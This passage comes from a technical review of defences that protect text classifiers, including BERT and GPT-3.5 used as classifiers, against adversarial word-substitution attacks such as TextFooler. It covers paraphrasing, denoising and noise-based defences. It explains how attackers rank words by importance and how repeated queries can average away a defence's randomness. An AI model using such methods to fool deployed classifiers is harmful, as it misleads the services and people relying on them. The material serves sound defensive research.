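| SST-2 | 9 words | 4.8% | 24.0% |

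Accuracy on unattacked text fell by at most half a percentage point. Larger rewriting models protected better. On SST-2, the share of attacks that failed rose from 11.3% with a 60-million-parameter model to 39.3% with a 3-billion-parameter one.

ATINTER's protection partly carries over to other datasets. The rewriter trained on SST-2 raised the share of failed attacks on AG News to 30.8%, far below the 73.0% reached by the rewriter trained on news. On MR it reached 29.3%, more than the rewriter trained on MR, probably because SST-2 has about six times as many training texts. It gave almost no protection on SST-2 against BAE, an attack that takes its substitute words from BERT. With the rewriter, 34.2% of these attacks failed, compared with 33.9% without a defence. Gupta and colleagues suspect that BAE's substitutes differ too much from the TextFooler substitutes the rewriter was trained on.

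### Are long texts the problem?

ATINTER's results in the DiffuseDef comparison differ greatly between datasets. Under the TextFooler attack, Li and colleagues measured an accuracy of 68.0% on AG News, higher than any other defence without a diffusion layer. On IMDB, ATINTER's accuracy was 25.0%, the lowest of all the defences they tested. All six of its accuracies under attack on these two datasets are whole percentages, which would be unlikely if each came from five runs of 1,000 texts. They may come from a much smaller sample, perhaps 100 texts, but even then chance could not explain the 43-point gap between the datasets.

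Length is a likely reason the rewriter protects reviews less well than news items. The reviews average 312 tokens and the news items 51, so under the comparison's limits an attacker can change about twice as many tokens in a review and send six times as many queries. The rewriter has to find more substitutions in a longer text, and the attacker has many more chances to find a substitution the rewriter misses. Truncation is a less likely cause. Gupta and colleagues limited their SST-2 rewriter to 128 tokens, and a similar limit would cut off most of a review, but BERT's accuracy on clean IMDB reviews was 94.3% with ATINTER, slightly higher than without it.

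However, ATINTER also does badly on short texts. QNLI's texts average 47 tokens, yet accuracy under TextFooler was only 43.0%, and the results on SST-2 and MR in the table above are no better than those on IMDB. The task seems to matter at least as much as the length. Many words in a news story point to its topic, so a rewriter can miss several substitutions without harm, whereas the sentiment of a short sentence may depend on one adjective. Long reviews should have the same advantage as news stories, and RSMI did much better on IMDB, so length probably does hurt ATINTER in particular. Comparing its failures on short and long reviews within IMDB would test this better than comparing datasets.

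### Asking a general-purpose model

A large language model can rewrite text without special training. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) attacked BERT with TextFooler, then asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite each altered text. When TextFooler could choose from up to 50 candidate replacements per word, rewriting raised BERT's accuracy on the attacked texts from 19.4% to 81.3% on AG News and from 2.8% to 73.5% on IMDB.

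These figures are hard to use because the prompt includes the correct label, and a defender who knew that label would not need a classifier. The prompt casts the model as a teacher grading a quiz and gives it the altered sentence, the classifier's wrong label and the correct one. The model must then write a sentence with the same meaning that the classifier will put in the correct category. Without the instruction to aim for the correct label, accuracy on AG News was 78%, which Moraffah and colleagues take as evidence that the method also works when the label is unknown. With a plain request for a paraphrase that mentioned no labels, accuracy was 52.7%. This is the most realistic of the three figures and the lowest, though it is still a large improvement on 19.4%.

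Other tests of paraphrasing gave better results. In *Reformulation is All You Need*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite each text in three ways, by paraphrasing it, summarising it, and translating it into another language and back. The classifier labels all three versions, and the majority label is used. On what appears to be SST-2 (a caption names AG News, but the text and the scores fit SST-2), accuracy rose from 4.7% to 79.1% on texts altered by TextFooler and from 91.7% to 92.1% on clean texts. They also trained three copies of GPT-2, a much smaller model, to imitate GPT-4o's rewriting of 10,000 sentences. With these models rewriting the texts, accuracy was 74.0% under TextFooler and 88.8% on clean texts.

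In *Text Laundering* (undated), Jiang, Shi and colleagues tested plain paraphrasing with ChatGPT. BERT's accuracy on attacked AG News items rose from 19.9% to 83.3%, about 30 points above Moraffah and colleagues' figure for much the same procedure. The prompt or model version may explain the difference. Jiang, Shi and colleagues also warn that paraphrasing pushes texts towards a formal style, which the classifier may not have seen in training. This might be why accuracy on clean AG News items fell by 4.3 points with RoBERTa, although it fell by only 1.3 with BERT.

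Both papers report that general-purpose models do far better than ATINTER on short film-review sentences, but the comparison may be unfair. *Text Laundering* gives ATINTER's accuracies under TextBugger as 40.5% on SST-2 and 45.7% on MR, the same figures that Gupta and colleagues published. Those figures came from attacks on the defended system, in which the attacker could keep changing words until the rewriter failed. ChatGPT seems to have received texts that an attacker had finished earlier, using only the undefended classifier. That test is much easier, because almost any rewording may undo such an attack. The same applies to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so none of the three models' accuracies should be compared with DiffuseDef's accuracy under attack.

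### Giving a reason for each edit

*ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is designed to rewrite text and explain what it changed. It uses DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The prompt tells the model to check first for odd characters and misspellings, then for unusual or inserted words, strange sentence structure, and inconsistencies of meaning. The model then decides whether the text has been attacked and returns a cleaned version with a short explanation.

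They protected GPT-3.5, used as a classifier, against PromptAttack, which uses a language model to write the adversarial text. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on texts that GPT-3.5 had originally classified correctly. The task in RTE is to decide whether one text follows from another, and in QQP whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Dataset | No defence | ExplainableGuard |
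|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.0% | 40.9% |
| RTE | 34.3% | 13.2% |
| QQP | 21.5% | 18.6% |
| IMDB | 38.7% | 30.1% |

On SST-2, the defence reduced the success rate of a stronger version of the attack, which includes worked examples in its prompt, from 75.2% to 48.6%. The protection is modest except on RTE, even though the defending model is more capable than the one it protects. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that another rewriting defence has better reported results on SST-2, and present the explanations as their main contribution.

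Two people rated the explanations for 40 successful repairs. Clarity averaged 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for a version without step-by-step reasoning. For 72.5% of the repairs, at least one rater would have trusted the system on similar texts, compared with 42.5% without the reasoning. But a clear explanation can be wrong. In one published example, the rewriter correctly changes "gaol" to "goal" in "long term gaol", but the explanation given, that the two words sound alike, is wrong because "gaol" is an old spelling of "jail" and is pronounced the same way. The ratings also leave out failed repairs, where a convincing explanation could do the most harm.

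### One model to refill and classify

In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) use the same model as denoiser and classifier. Their method, SelfDenoise, applies mask-and-refill to several copies of a text, using a prompted generative model instead of BERT. The model fills the masks under one prompt and classifies each completed copy under a second, and a majority vote decides the final label. The method needs no training.

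They tested it on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford, with 200 texts per dataset. Here the attacker queried the system with the defence in place.

| Version | SST-2, clean | SST-2, DeepWordBug | SST-2, TextBugger | AG News, clean | AG News, DeepWordBug | AG News, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca alone | 89.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% | 85.0% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| Masked copies, gaps left | 84.0% | 52.5% | 48.0% | 82.0% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
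| Masked copies, gaps refilled | 90.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% | 84.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |

Refilling improves on Alpaca alone by 10 to 16 points. These gains are well outside the sampling error of about three points per figure, but much smaller than those in the replayed tests above.

It is surprising that refilling helps in this test, since SelfDenoise masked only 5% of the words, or about two in a news item, and left most of the altered words visible. A likely explanation is that Alpaca has to write out the whole sentence to fill the gaps, and while doing so corrects misspellings, which both attacks use. If so, SelfDenoise protects the classifier mainly by rewriting the text, and the masks matter little. Asking Alpaca to copy out the text with no masks would test this.

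Ji and colleagues also calculate a guarantee that the label will stay the same if an attacker replaces up to a certain share of the words, whatever the replacements are. This needs heavy masking, because a masked copy that hides every word the attacker changed is identical to one made from the clean text. If the attacker changed two words in a 40-word text, a copy that hides 36 words has an 81% chance of hiding both. At mask rates of 70% or more, however, SelfDenoise deletes the masks and leaves the gaps unfilled, because guessing most of a text could easily change its meaning. The best settings for guarantees covering 5% or more of the words all used such rates, so refilling contributes nothing to those guarantees.

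### Rewriting an instruction or aligning its representation

Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared rewriting with a method that corrects hidden representations in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*. Their attacks change the instruction that tells a language model how to classify the texts, not the texts themselves. The same instruction applies to every text, so one damaging edit can reduce accuracy on a whole dataset. DeepWordBug turned "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text" into "Evaluane the sentiment", and TextFooler turned it into "Estimating the emotion". The search kept the edits that reduced accuracy most, but could not change category names or common function words.

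The experiments used two models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and the smaller Flan-T5 Large. The datasets were SST-2, QNLI and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, with six instructions for each. Agrawal and colleagues measured the performance drop rate:

drop = 1 − (accuracy with the altered instruction) / (accuracy with the clean instruction)

If accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, for example, the drop is 0.10. They compared these methods:

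- Self-denoising gives the model a few examples of repaired instructions and asks it to repair the current one. The iterative version feeds the result back in until it stops changing, or for at most five rounds.
- Fine-tuned self-denoising does the same after training the model on 2,900 pairs of altered and clean texts.
- Instruction ensembling samples several rewritten instructions, classifies each text with all of them, and takes a vote.
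- Perplexity smoothing masks influential words, has a masked language model refill them, and keeps the versions with the lowest perplexity, meaning those a language model finds least surprising.
- Representation alignment trains the model to compute similar hidden states for altered and clean instructions.

For the last of these, Agrawal and colleagues freeze the model and add small trainable matrices, known as LoRA adapters. They then take a clean instruction i and its altered version i′ from the same 2,900 pairs, compute their hidden states h(i) and h(i′) at the model's middle layer, and train the adapters to minimise

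1 − h(i)·h(i′) / (‖h(i)‖ ‖h(i′)‖)

This is the cosine distance, which is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. They chose the middle layer as a compromise, expecting earlier layers to suit misspellings and later ones to suit changes of wording. After training, the model processes the altered instruction as it stands, and its hidden state should be close to the one the clean instruction would produce.

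The table gives the average drop for each type of attack. The last column shows how much smaller the overall drop is than without a defence.

| Method | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | Reduction in drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.174 | 0.077 | – |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.182 | 0.110 | −16.3% |
| Instruction ensembling | 0.130 | 0.037 | 33.3% |
| Representation alignment | 0.113 | 0.053 | 33.8% |
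| Self-denoising, one round | 0.130 | 0.016 | 41.7% |
| Self-denoising, iterative | 0.125 | 0.015 | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuned self-denoising, iterative | 0.072 | 0.030 | 59.2% |

Self-denoising is clearly the best method on average, but the advantage of the prompted versions comes entirely from correcting misspellings. They remove about four fifths of the damage done by DeepWordBug, because "Evaluane" is an obvious misspelling of "Evaluate". Against TextFooler, alignment does slightly better than either prompted version. "Estimating the emotion" contains no visible mistake, so a model without special training may not detect anything to repair. Perplexity smoothing made the damage worse under both attacks, probably because a fluent instruction can easily differ in meaning from the original.

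The fairest comparison is between alignment and fine-tuned self-denoising, because both train small adapters on the same pairs. Self-denoising has a smaller drop than alignment under both TextFooler (0.072 versus 0.113) and DeepWordBug (0.030 versus 0.053). On CoLA alone, alignment has a slightly smaller drop (0.052 versus 0.055).

This is evidence against one way of correcting representations, but it is only weak evidence about denoisers such as TMD or DiffuseDef. Alignment changes the model during training and has no separate component that corrects hidden states at inference, so it is closer to adversarial training than to denoising. Unlike DiffuseDef's diffusion layer, it is also trained on altered texts. It constrains only the middle layer, so the two hidden states can drift apart again in later layers.

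Instructions are also unusually easy to rewrite. There are a limited number of ways to ask for the sentiment of a text, and losing a little detail rarely matters. But a news story or a review contains names, numbers and opinions that a rewriter can't infer from the task. A test that used a prompted rewriter and DiffuseDef with the same classifier, and let an attacker query both systems, would be much more informative.

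### Cost, inspection and the freedom to change content

Rewriting takes more computing time because a generative model produces its output one token at a time. ATINTER with BERT took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for a defence that only retrains the classifier. The gap is much wider for large models. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so an 8-billion-parameter model that reads 256 tokens and writes another 256 performs about 8 trillion operations, some 30 times DiffuseDef's 267 billion. ExplainableGuard's reasoning adds many more tokens, and Guan and colleagues consider ExplainableGuard too slow for real-time use with heavy traffic. But a defender can repair an instruction once and reuse it for every text, and a rewriter needs no access to the classifier's hidden states. The ATINTER model trained to protect BERT on SST-2 also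 raised the share of failed attacks against RoBERTa from 5.0% to 25.1%.

A person can compare a rewritten text with the input, but can't read a denoised hidden state, which is a table of numbers. Li and colleagues turned DiffuseDef's hidden states back into words using the part of BERT that predicts masked words, but this gives only a rough idea of what the classifier head responds to.

Someone who reads the cleaned text may still miss a mistake. In one news item from Moraffah and colleagues' tests, consumer prices had fallen because a sharp rise in energy costs had reversed. After the attack and the rewrite, prices had fallen "due to a significant increase in energy costs". The sentence is fluent, and the classifier correctly labelled it Business with 99.9% confidence. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to check the sentence against the attacked text, which was itself garbled on this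 point ("a sharp run up in energy costs quashed").

A rewriter can add, remove or reverse any statement, whereas a hidden-state denoiser doesn't change the text. Training ATINTER on clean texts left unchanged reduces this risk somewhat, but asking a model to paraphrase or summarise makes changes more likely. The defender can limit the damage by using the rewritten text only for classification and the original for everything else.

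A capable rewriter may also determine the label. If it treats a review as favourable and edits the wording to match, as ExplainableGuard did when it changed "hate" to "love", the classifier only repeats that label. It might then be simpler to ask the large model for the label directly. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 classified 70.9% of news items correctly under TextFooler without any defence, while BERT classified 52.7% correctly when given GPT-3.5's plain paraphrases of attacked items. The two tests used different samples and attacks, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, a rewriting defence should be more accurate than direct classification by the same model to justify the extra step.

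## Why are attack words harder to find once a model denoises?

Attacks such as TextFooler begin by working out which words matter most, so a defence can protect a classifier just by making that step fail. In the DiffuseDef paper, Li and colleagues credit denoising with this effect, citing Wang and colleagues, who had argued the same for RMLM. Denoising may flatten the importance scores, so that no single word matters much. Or the randomness in most denoisers may make the attacker measure the scores wrongly and rank the words in the wrong order.

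The headline about the striker, again with invented numbers, shows the difference:

| Word removed | Plain classifier | Flattened | Blurred, first attempt | Blurred, second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| striker | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| fans | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| United | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

With flattened scores, the attacker still ranks "striker" first, but replacing it achieves little. If each swap lowers confidence in Sports by 0.30, two swaps take it from 0.91 to below 0.5. If each lowers it by 0.05, the attacker needs nine swaps, more than an eight-word headline allows. With blurred scores, the classifier depends on "striker" as much as before, but the attacker may replace "fans" first.

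Flattening should therefore also help against an attacker who never queries the defended model. Blurring only hides the weakness, and an attacker can average away much of the blur by repeating each query.

### Noise alone can hide the important words

The clearest evidence for blurring comes from AdvFooler (Hoang et al., 2023), a defence that has no denoiser. It adds a little Gaussian noise inside the network at each query. It needs no training and has no model of what clean text looks like.

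Their main theorem covers noise in one hidden layer. It states that each importance score becomes a Gaussian variable centred on its old value. To see why, split the classifier into h, which computes the hidden state, and g, which turns it into scores. The defence adds a vector v of independent random numbers, each with variance ν. If v is small, the score for the correct label y changes almost linearly:

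g_y(h(x) + v) ≈ g_y(h(x)) + a·v

Here a is the gradient of g_y at h(x), which gives the rate at which the score changes with each number in the hidden state. The attacker then queries the text without word w. That query has a gradient b of its own and draws fresh noise v′. Subtracting one score from the other gives

I_new(w) ≈ I(w) + a·v − b·v′

The product a·v is the sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … . Multiplying a random number by a₁ multiplies its variance by a₁², and the variances of independent numbers add up, so a·v has variance ν‖a‖². The same reasoning applies to b·v′, and the minus sign makes no difference:

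variance of I_new(w) ≈ ν(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

The published theorem has ‖a‖ + ‖b‖ without the squares, which must be a slip. For example, if a = (3, 4) and ν = 0.01, the variance of a·v is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, which equals ν‖a‖², whereas ν‖a‖ is 0.05. The slip doesn't affect the experiments because they don't depend on the formula.

The formula also slightly overstates how much the noise disturbs the ranking. An attacker normally queries the intact text only once, so the term a·v is the same in every word's score, and only the noise in the queries with a word removed can change the ranking.

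In practice AdvFooler adds noise at every layer. The version in the main tests adds it only to the vector at the opening marker, just after each layer's attention step. Hoang and colleagues set the amount so that clean accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. These are their results for BERT under TextFooler:

| Defence | AG News, accuracy under attack | AG News, queries | IMDB, accuracy under attack | IMDB, queries |
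|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 317 | 11.9% | 439 |
| AdvFooler | 50.1% | 701 | 49.1% | 2,760 |
| TMD | 51.6% | 745 | 45.1% | 2,736 |

Plain noise did about as well as TMD, which projects every text's embedding among those of clean texts. With 1,000 texts per test, neither difference in accuracy is clearly larger than chance would produce. TMD's accuracy and query count are therefore no evidence that projection recovers the clean text, since plain noise, which isn't designed to recover it, can match both. The result doesn't show that TMD works only by being random, though. In Nguyen and Luu's own experiments, a version with a poorer generator was also random and gave almost no protection.

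Noise also helps a model that is already more robust. On AG News, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 49.9% to 63.2% for a model trained with FreeLB, the adversarial training method that FreeLB++ builds on. Plain BERT gained the same 13.3 points.

The extra queries come almost entirely from the second stage of the attack, when the attacker tries substitutes. The first stage, ranking the words, takes about 44 queries for an average news item, with or without a defence. Hoang and colleagues conclude that the attacker ranks the wrong words first and then has to try more substitutes. That is plausible, but the noise also disturbs the comparison between substitutes. An attacker who tries 50 candidates and keeps the one with the lowest score will often keep one that scored low only because of the noise. The experiments don't show how much of the protection comes from each stage.

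### How often does the attacker rank two words wrongly?

Suppose two words have true importance scores of 0.30 and 0.10, and each measured score carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. The difference between the measured scores averages 0.20, with a standard deviation of √(0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.21. The attacker ranks the words wrongly when this difference is negative, which happens about 17% of the time.

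An attacker who queries the model nine times per word and averages the results cuts the noise to a third, or 0.05 per score. The order is then wrong only about 0.2% of the time. Now suppose that denoising also shrinks the gap between the true scores from 0.20 to 0.05:

| Gap between true scores | Wrong order, one query per word | Wrong order, average of nine queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 17% | 0.2% |
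| 0.05 | 41% | 24% |

With the smaller gap, a single measurement is not much better than guessing, and after nine queries the attacker is still wrong about a quarter of the time. To get back to an error rate of 0.2%, the attacker would need 144 queries per word, because a gap four times smaller requires sixteen times as many queries.

Flattening and blurring therefore reinforce each other. Flattening alone would not disturb the ranking, since an attacker can still rank two words whose scores differ by a thousandth if the model has no randomness. A modest amount of noise seriously hinders the attacker only when the scores are already close together. A defence that does a little of each can protect much better than the two effects would separately, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

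### Does DiffuseDef flatten the scores?

For each text in the AG News test set, Li and colleagues measured the highest importance score of any word, using a model trained with FreeLB++, with and without the diffusion layer. Very high maximum scores were notably less common with the diffusion layer. A word with a very high score gives the attacker an obvious place to start, so the search should be harder when fewer texts contain one.

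This is evidence for flattening rather than blurring. If DiffuseDef mainly added randomness to the scores, high maximum scores should have become more common, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. For example, in a 43-word news item where no word matters, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to each score would produce a highest measured score of about 0.33 on average.

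Another possible explanation is that the model has simply become more confident, which also shrinks importance scores measured as probabilities. Suppose a two-label classifier favours the right label by 2 logits, and removing a word reduces the lead to 1. Its confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73, so the word scores 0.15. If every logit were five times larger, the confidence would fall from 0.99995 to 0.993, and the word would score 0.007. The second classifier is no more robust, since it assigns the same label as the first to every text. Measuring the scores in logits, alongside the model's usual lead on clean texts, would show whether this is happening with DiffuseDef.

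Deleting a word is also a slightly different test from replacing it. A diffusion layer may compensate well for a missing word but poorly for a misleading substitute. Deletion scores would then differ less between words, making the words harder to rank, but the right substitutes would be no less harmful.

The average number of queries rose sharply too. The table compares FreeLB++ alone with FreeLB++ and DiffuseDef:

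| Dataset | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 426 → 877 | 430 → 972 | 390 → 910 |
| IMDB | 784 → 3,174 | 829 → 4,348 | 426 → 2,842 |
| QNLI | 253 → 485 | 279 → 587 | 226 → 543 |

Li and colleagues give both explanations. They cite the lower maximum scores. They also note that attacks need more queries against denoising defences in general than against adversarial training, and attribute this to random hidden states that make the model's outputs uncertain.

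### Averaging should weaken a defence that relies on confusion

Averaging DiffuseDef's copies made it much stronger, which suggests that it doesn't work mainly by blurring. If it did, averaging should have helped the attacker, as it did with the random masks that Moon and colleagues tested.

The query counts follow the same pattern. With a single copy, the attacker needed about 430 queries against DiffuseDef with one denoising step and about 780 with thirty. With ten copies and the usual five steps, the attacker needed 877, even though the extra copies should make the outputs steadier.

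This seriously weakens the idea that more randomness always means more protection, but it does not rule out blurring. Noise confuses the attacker but also produces accidental wrong labels. Averaging makes those labels rarer, which would raise both accuracy and the number of queries.

Hoang and colleagues found signs of both effects. As they increased AdvFooler's noise, accuracy under attack generally rose until clean accuracy began to fall, and then both fell. They also tested RanMASK, a defence that hides up to 90% of the words in each of several copies of a text and combines the results. With only one copy, its accuracy on AG News was 0% under all three attacks. A very erratic model confuses the attacker but makes so many mistakes that the attacker hardly needs to search.

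Averaging could therefore help DiffuseDef by reducing the noise in an overly noisy model to a useful level. A simple check would be to compare the clean accuracy of a single denoised copy with that of the averaged version. If the two are close, accidental errors are probably rare on clean texts, though they could still be common on altered texts near the decision boundary.

The position of the noise gives another reason to doubt that blurring provides most of DiffuseDef's protection. When Hoang and colleagues randomised one layer at a time, noise in an early layer protected BERT better than noise in a later one. DiffuseDef adds its noise only after the last layer. Flattening probably contributes more than blurring, but nobody has measured the two separately.

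### An experiment that would separate the two effects

The most direct test would run the same attack on DiffuseDef twice, once as usual and once with the same random numbers for every query. When the intact text and the text without a word receive the same noise v, most of it cancels:

I_new(w) ≈ I(w) + (a − b)·v, with variance ν‖a − b‖²

Removing one word often changes the gradient only slightly, so a and b should be similar. With a = (3, 4), b = (3, 3.8) and ν = 0.01, the noise in the importance score has a standard deviation of 0.70 when each query draws its own random numbers and 0.02 when the queries share them. Sharing them would therefore remove almost all the blurring from the importance scores the attacker sees, but any flattening would remain.

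All the altered versions of a sentence must share the same random numbers. If the model were only made to return the same answer whenever it received the same text, each version would still get its own random numbers, so the scores would be repeatable but the ranking would be wrong. The experimenter should also repeat the attack with several sets of numbers in case one is unusual.

The accuracy lost in the second run, after allowing for accidental errors, would measure how much randomness contributes during the search. Any remaining accuracy above the base model's would come from flattening or some other lasting change to the classifier. A third run could add noise to the base model without denoising, using enough to make its confidence scores fluctuate as much as DiffuseDef's. If the noisy base model did as well as DiffuseDef, the diffusion layer would be unnecessary.

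Liu and Wei fixed the random numbers in this way when they tested image purification, and found that most of the protection depended on randomness. The purifier's own random numbers caused about 170 times as much variance in the purified images as small changes in the input did. When both the image and the random numbers varied, a cloud of altered images with a radius of 1.0 spread to a radius of 3.3 after purification.

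These figures won't carry over to DiffuseDef, which adds much less noise and averages its copies.

In the closest existing test on text, the attacker never queried the defences, so their randomness could not mislead its search. Hoang and colleagues ran HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose its substitutions, on plain BERT. They then gave the finished adversarial texts to each defence five times and took the most common label.

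| Defence | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 59.3% |
| TMD | 44.2% | 63.3% |
| AdvFooler | 48.3% | 77.3% |

TMD gained only 6.5 and 4.0 points here, compared with 14.8 and 33.2 points when TextFooler had to search against it. HotFlip and TextFooler produce different texts, so the difference in gains is not an exact measure of the search's effect. It still suggests that much of TMD's protection comes from obstructing the search and little from correcting texts that already fool the classifier.

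AdvFooler's larger gains are puzzling. If noise leaves each score centred on its old value, as the theorem assumes, a text on the wrong side of the boundary should stay there more often than not. Yet on IMDB AdvFooler corrected about 55% of the texts that had fooled BERT. Hoang and colleagues suspect that the noise turns BERT into a smoothed classifier, which effectively averages over the neighbourhood of each text. If an adversarial text sits in a small pocket of wrong answers surrounded by right ones, noise will usually move it out. The theorem's approximation can't represent such pockets because it assumes the score changes linearly. So noise may also protect a model in a way that doesn't depend on confusing the attacker, and a comparison with fixed random numbers would have to allow for that.

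### What a high query count can mean

A higher query count helps a service that charges per query or blocks users who send too many. But the count can rise for reasons unrelated to recovering the original meaning.

AdvFooler more than doubled the query count on AG News without a denoiser. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested parts of RMLM separately on IMDB. Randomly corrupting the words, with no repair model, raised TextFooler's average from 412 queries to 818, and adding the repair model raised it only to 904. With corruption alone, the attacker also changed 38% of the words, compared with 20% against plain BERT, which fits the idea that it was picking less important words.

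In the same experiment, BERT-Attack still succeeded almost every time, even though it needed more than twice as many queries. Its average rose from 373 queries to 868 with random corruption alone, and to 872 with the repair model added.

A defence can also protect well without a high query count. On IMDB, Hoang and colleagues tested SAFER, an ensembling method that averages over random synonyms. Under TextFooler, SAFER had an accuracy of 50.5% with an average of 1,262 queries, while RanMASK had 35.8% with 2,392. They also tested MAYA, an attack that paraphrases whole phrases as well as replacing words. TMD raised accuracy under MAYA from 4.8% to 28.0%, although the attacker made slightly fewer queries than against plain BERT (168 compared with 173).

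Some attacks make nearly the same number of queries whether or not the model denoises. PWWS looks for the best substitute for every word before it replaces any, so it makes most of its queries whether or not the attack succeeds. On IMDB it made 1,543 queries against plain BERT and 1,619 against RMLM, even though far fewer of the attacks on RMLM succeeded.

A stronger defence also raises the average number of queries because more attacks fail. A successful attack stops as soon as the label changes, while a failed one continues until the attacker runs out of permitted changes or queries. The TextAttack library's usual average includes both. On AG News, about 58% of TextFooler's attacks failed against FreeLB++ and 89% failed with DiffuseDef. By a rough calculation, the larger share of failures could have raised the average from 426 to 660 at most. The actual figure was 877, so individual attacks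 must also have become longer, but part of the increase comes from failures already counted in the accuracy figures.

In the extreme case, a classifier could report a confidence of 1 for whatever label it predicts. Every importance score would then be zero until the label changed, and the attacker would have to guess which words to replace. The hidden states would not change. Hoang and colleagues raised a similar objection to their own defence and checked that AdvFooler's confidence scores remained informative. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 2.3 percentage points on AG News and 6.9 on IMDB, compared with 3.9 and 6.3 for plain BERT. To find out whether a denoiser has recovered a text's meaning, a researcher has to compare the denoiser's output with the clean text or the clean text's hidden state.

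## When does denoising change the meaning of a text?

In the DiffuseDef paper, Li and colleagues warn that denoising "might lead to very different representations of clean text and adversarial text" and so change the meaning. The warning is one sentence in their review of earlier defences, and no experiment tests it directly. They argue that averaging the denoised copies deals with the problem. Their evidence is that DiffuseDef still classifies clean texts accurately, which shows that denoising preserved the label but not whether it preserved the rest of the meaning.

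Semantic drift covers only the changes of meaning that the denoiser introduces. If an attacker turns "striker" into "attacker" and the denoiser leaves the word alone, the denoiser has failed to repair the text but has not caused drift. If it also changes "apologises" to "surrenders", that second change is drift. Drift can affect clean texts as well as attacked ones.

### Recovery, damage and the remaining gap

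Let h be the hidden state of a clean text, h′ the hidden state of its attacked version, and D the denoiser. Three distances describe what the denoiser does:

- The recovery error, ‖D(h′) − h‖, is how far the repaired state of the attacked text lies from the original clean state.
- The damage to clean text, ‖D(h) − h‖, is how far the denoiser moves a text that nobody attacked.
- The remaining gap, ‖D(h′) − D(h)‖, is how far apart the clean and attacked texts lie after both have gone through the denoiser.

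Recovery error and damage compare an output with the original. The remaining gap compares two outputs with each other, so it can shrink even when both have lost their meaning. Suppose the clean state is (4, 3) and the attack moves it to (1, −1), a distance of 5. Some simple denoisers give these results:

| Denoiser | Clean text becomes | Attacked text becomes | Recovery error | Damage | Remaining gap |
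|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | (4, 3) | (1, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Sends every text to (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Halves every number | (2, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 4.95 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Adds (3, 4) to every state | (7, 7) | (4, 3) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Sending every text to one point closes the gap between the clean and attacked texts, but it erases every difference between a football story and a report on interest rates. Halving both numbers halves the gap, but the attacked text ends up almost as far from its original as before. If the classifier labels a text Sports whenever the second number is positive, the attacked text also keeps its wrong label. Adding (3, 4) to every text restores the attacked text exactly, but the same shift changes the meaning of the clean text, and the gap stays the same.

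Any two of these distances limit the third, because no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two together:

|damage − gap| ≤ recovery error ≤ damage + gap

A small gap therefore guarantees good recovery only if the damage is small too.

No denoiser can bring all three to zero for every text. A newspaper might genuinely print "Attacker apologises to United supporters after angry outburst" about a real assault. The denoiser has no way to tell this headline from the attacked version of the striker story, since the words and the hidden state h′ are identical. Whatever it returns, the distance to h is its recovery error if the text was attacked, and the distance to h′ is the damage if the text was genuine. The two must add up to at least the distance between h and h′:

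‖D(h′) − h‖ + ‖D(h′) − h′‖ ≥ ‖h′ − h‖

A denoiser that repairs the attacked story well therefore has to damage the genuine one. It can only bet on whichever is more common.

The distance a text's representation moves is also an imperfect measure of how much its meaning changes. A short move across the boundary between two topics can change the meaning more than a long move in a direction that reflects the text's length.

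### Which distance did DiffuseDef reduce?

Li and colleagues report the average distance between the hidden states of clean and adversarial texts, without and with the diffusion layer:

| Base model | Straight-line distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| FreeLB++ | 12.53 → 10.66 | 0.35 → 0.27 |
| RSMI | 9.72 → 8.61 | 0.24 → 0.21 |

The paper gives no formula, so the reader has to infer which distance the figures measure. Each figure describes a complete system. For FreeLB++ alone, both hidden states come straight from the encoder. For DiffuseDef, both have presumably passed through the diffusion layer, which would make 10.66 the remaining gap. The paper also says DiffuseDef moves the adversarial example closer to the clean one, which would fit the recovery error, but the remaining gap seems more likely. The figures don't measure damage to clean text under either reading.

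Both defences move the attacked text's state only part of the way back towards the original's. FreeLB++ reduces the straight-line distance between the two states by 15% and the typical angle between them from about 49 to 43 degrees. RSMI reduces the distance by 11%.

If 10.66 is the remaining gap, the attacked text may not even have ended up nearer to its original. By the inequality above, the recovery error is certain to be below 12.53 only if the damage is below 1.87, which is a shift of about 0.07 in each of the vector's 768 numbers. On the noise schedule calculated earlier, the first of DiffuseDef's five passes may already shift each number by about 0.03, so the damage could easily exceed 1.87.

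Shrinking every state towards zero, as in the halving example, can't explain the drop in cosine distance, because it would leave the angles unchanged. But the diffusion layer might still pull every state towards a common average, which would narrow the angles between all texts. Checking for this requires a control that is missing, the distance between unrelated clean texts. If two arbitrary news stories also moved 15% closer together, the attacked story would be no easier to match with its original than before.

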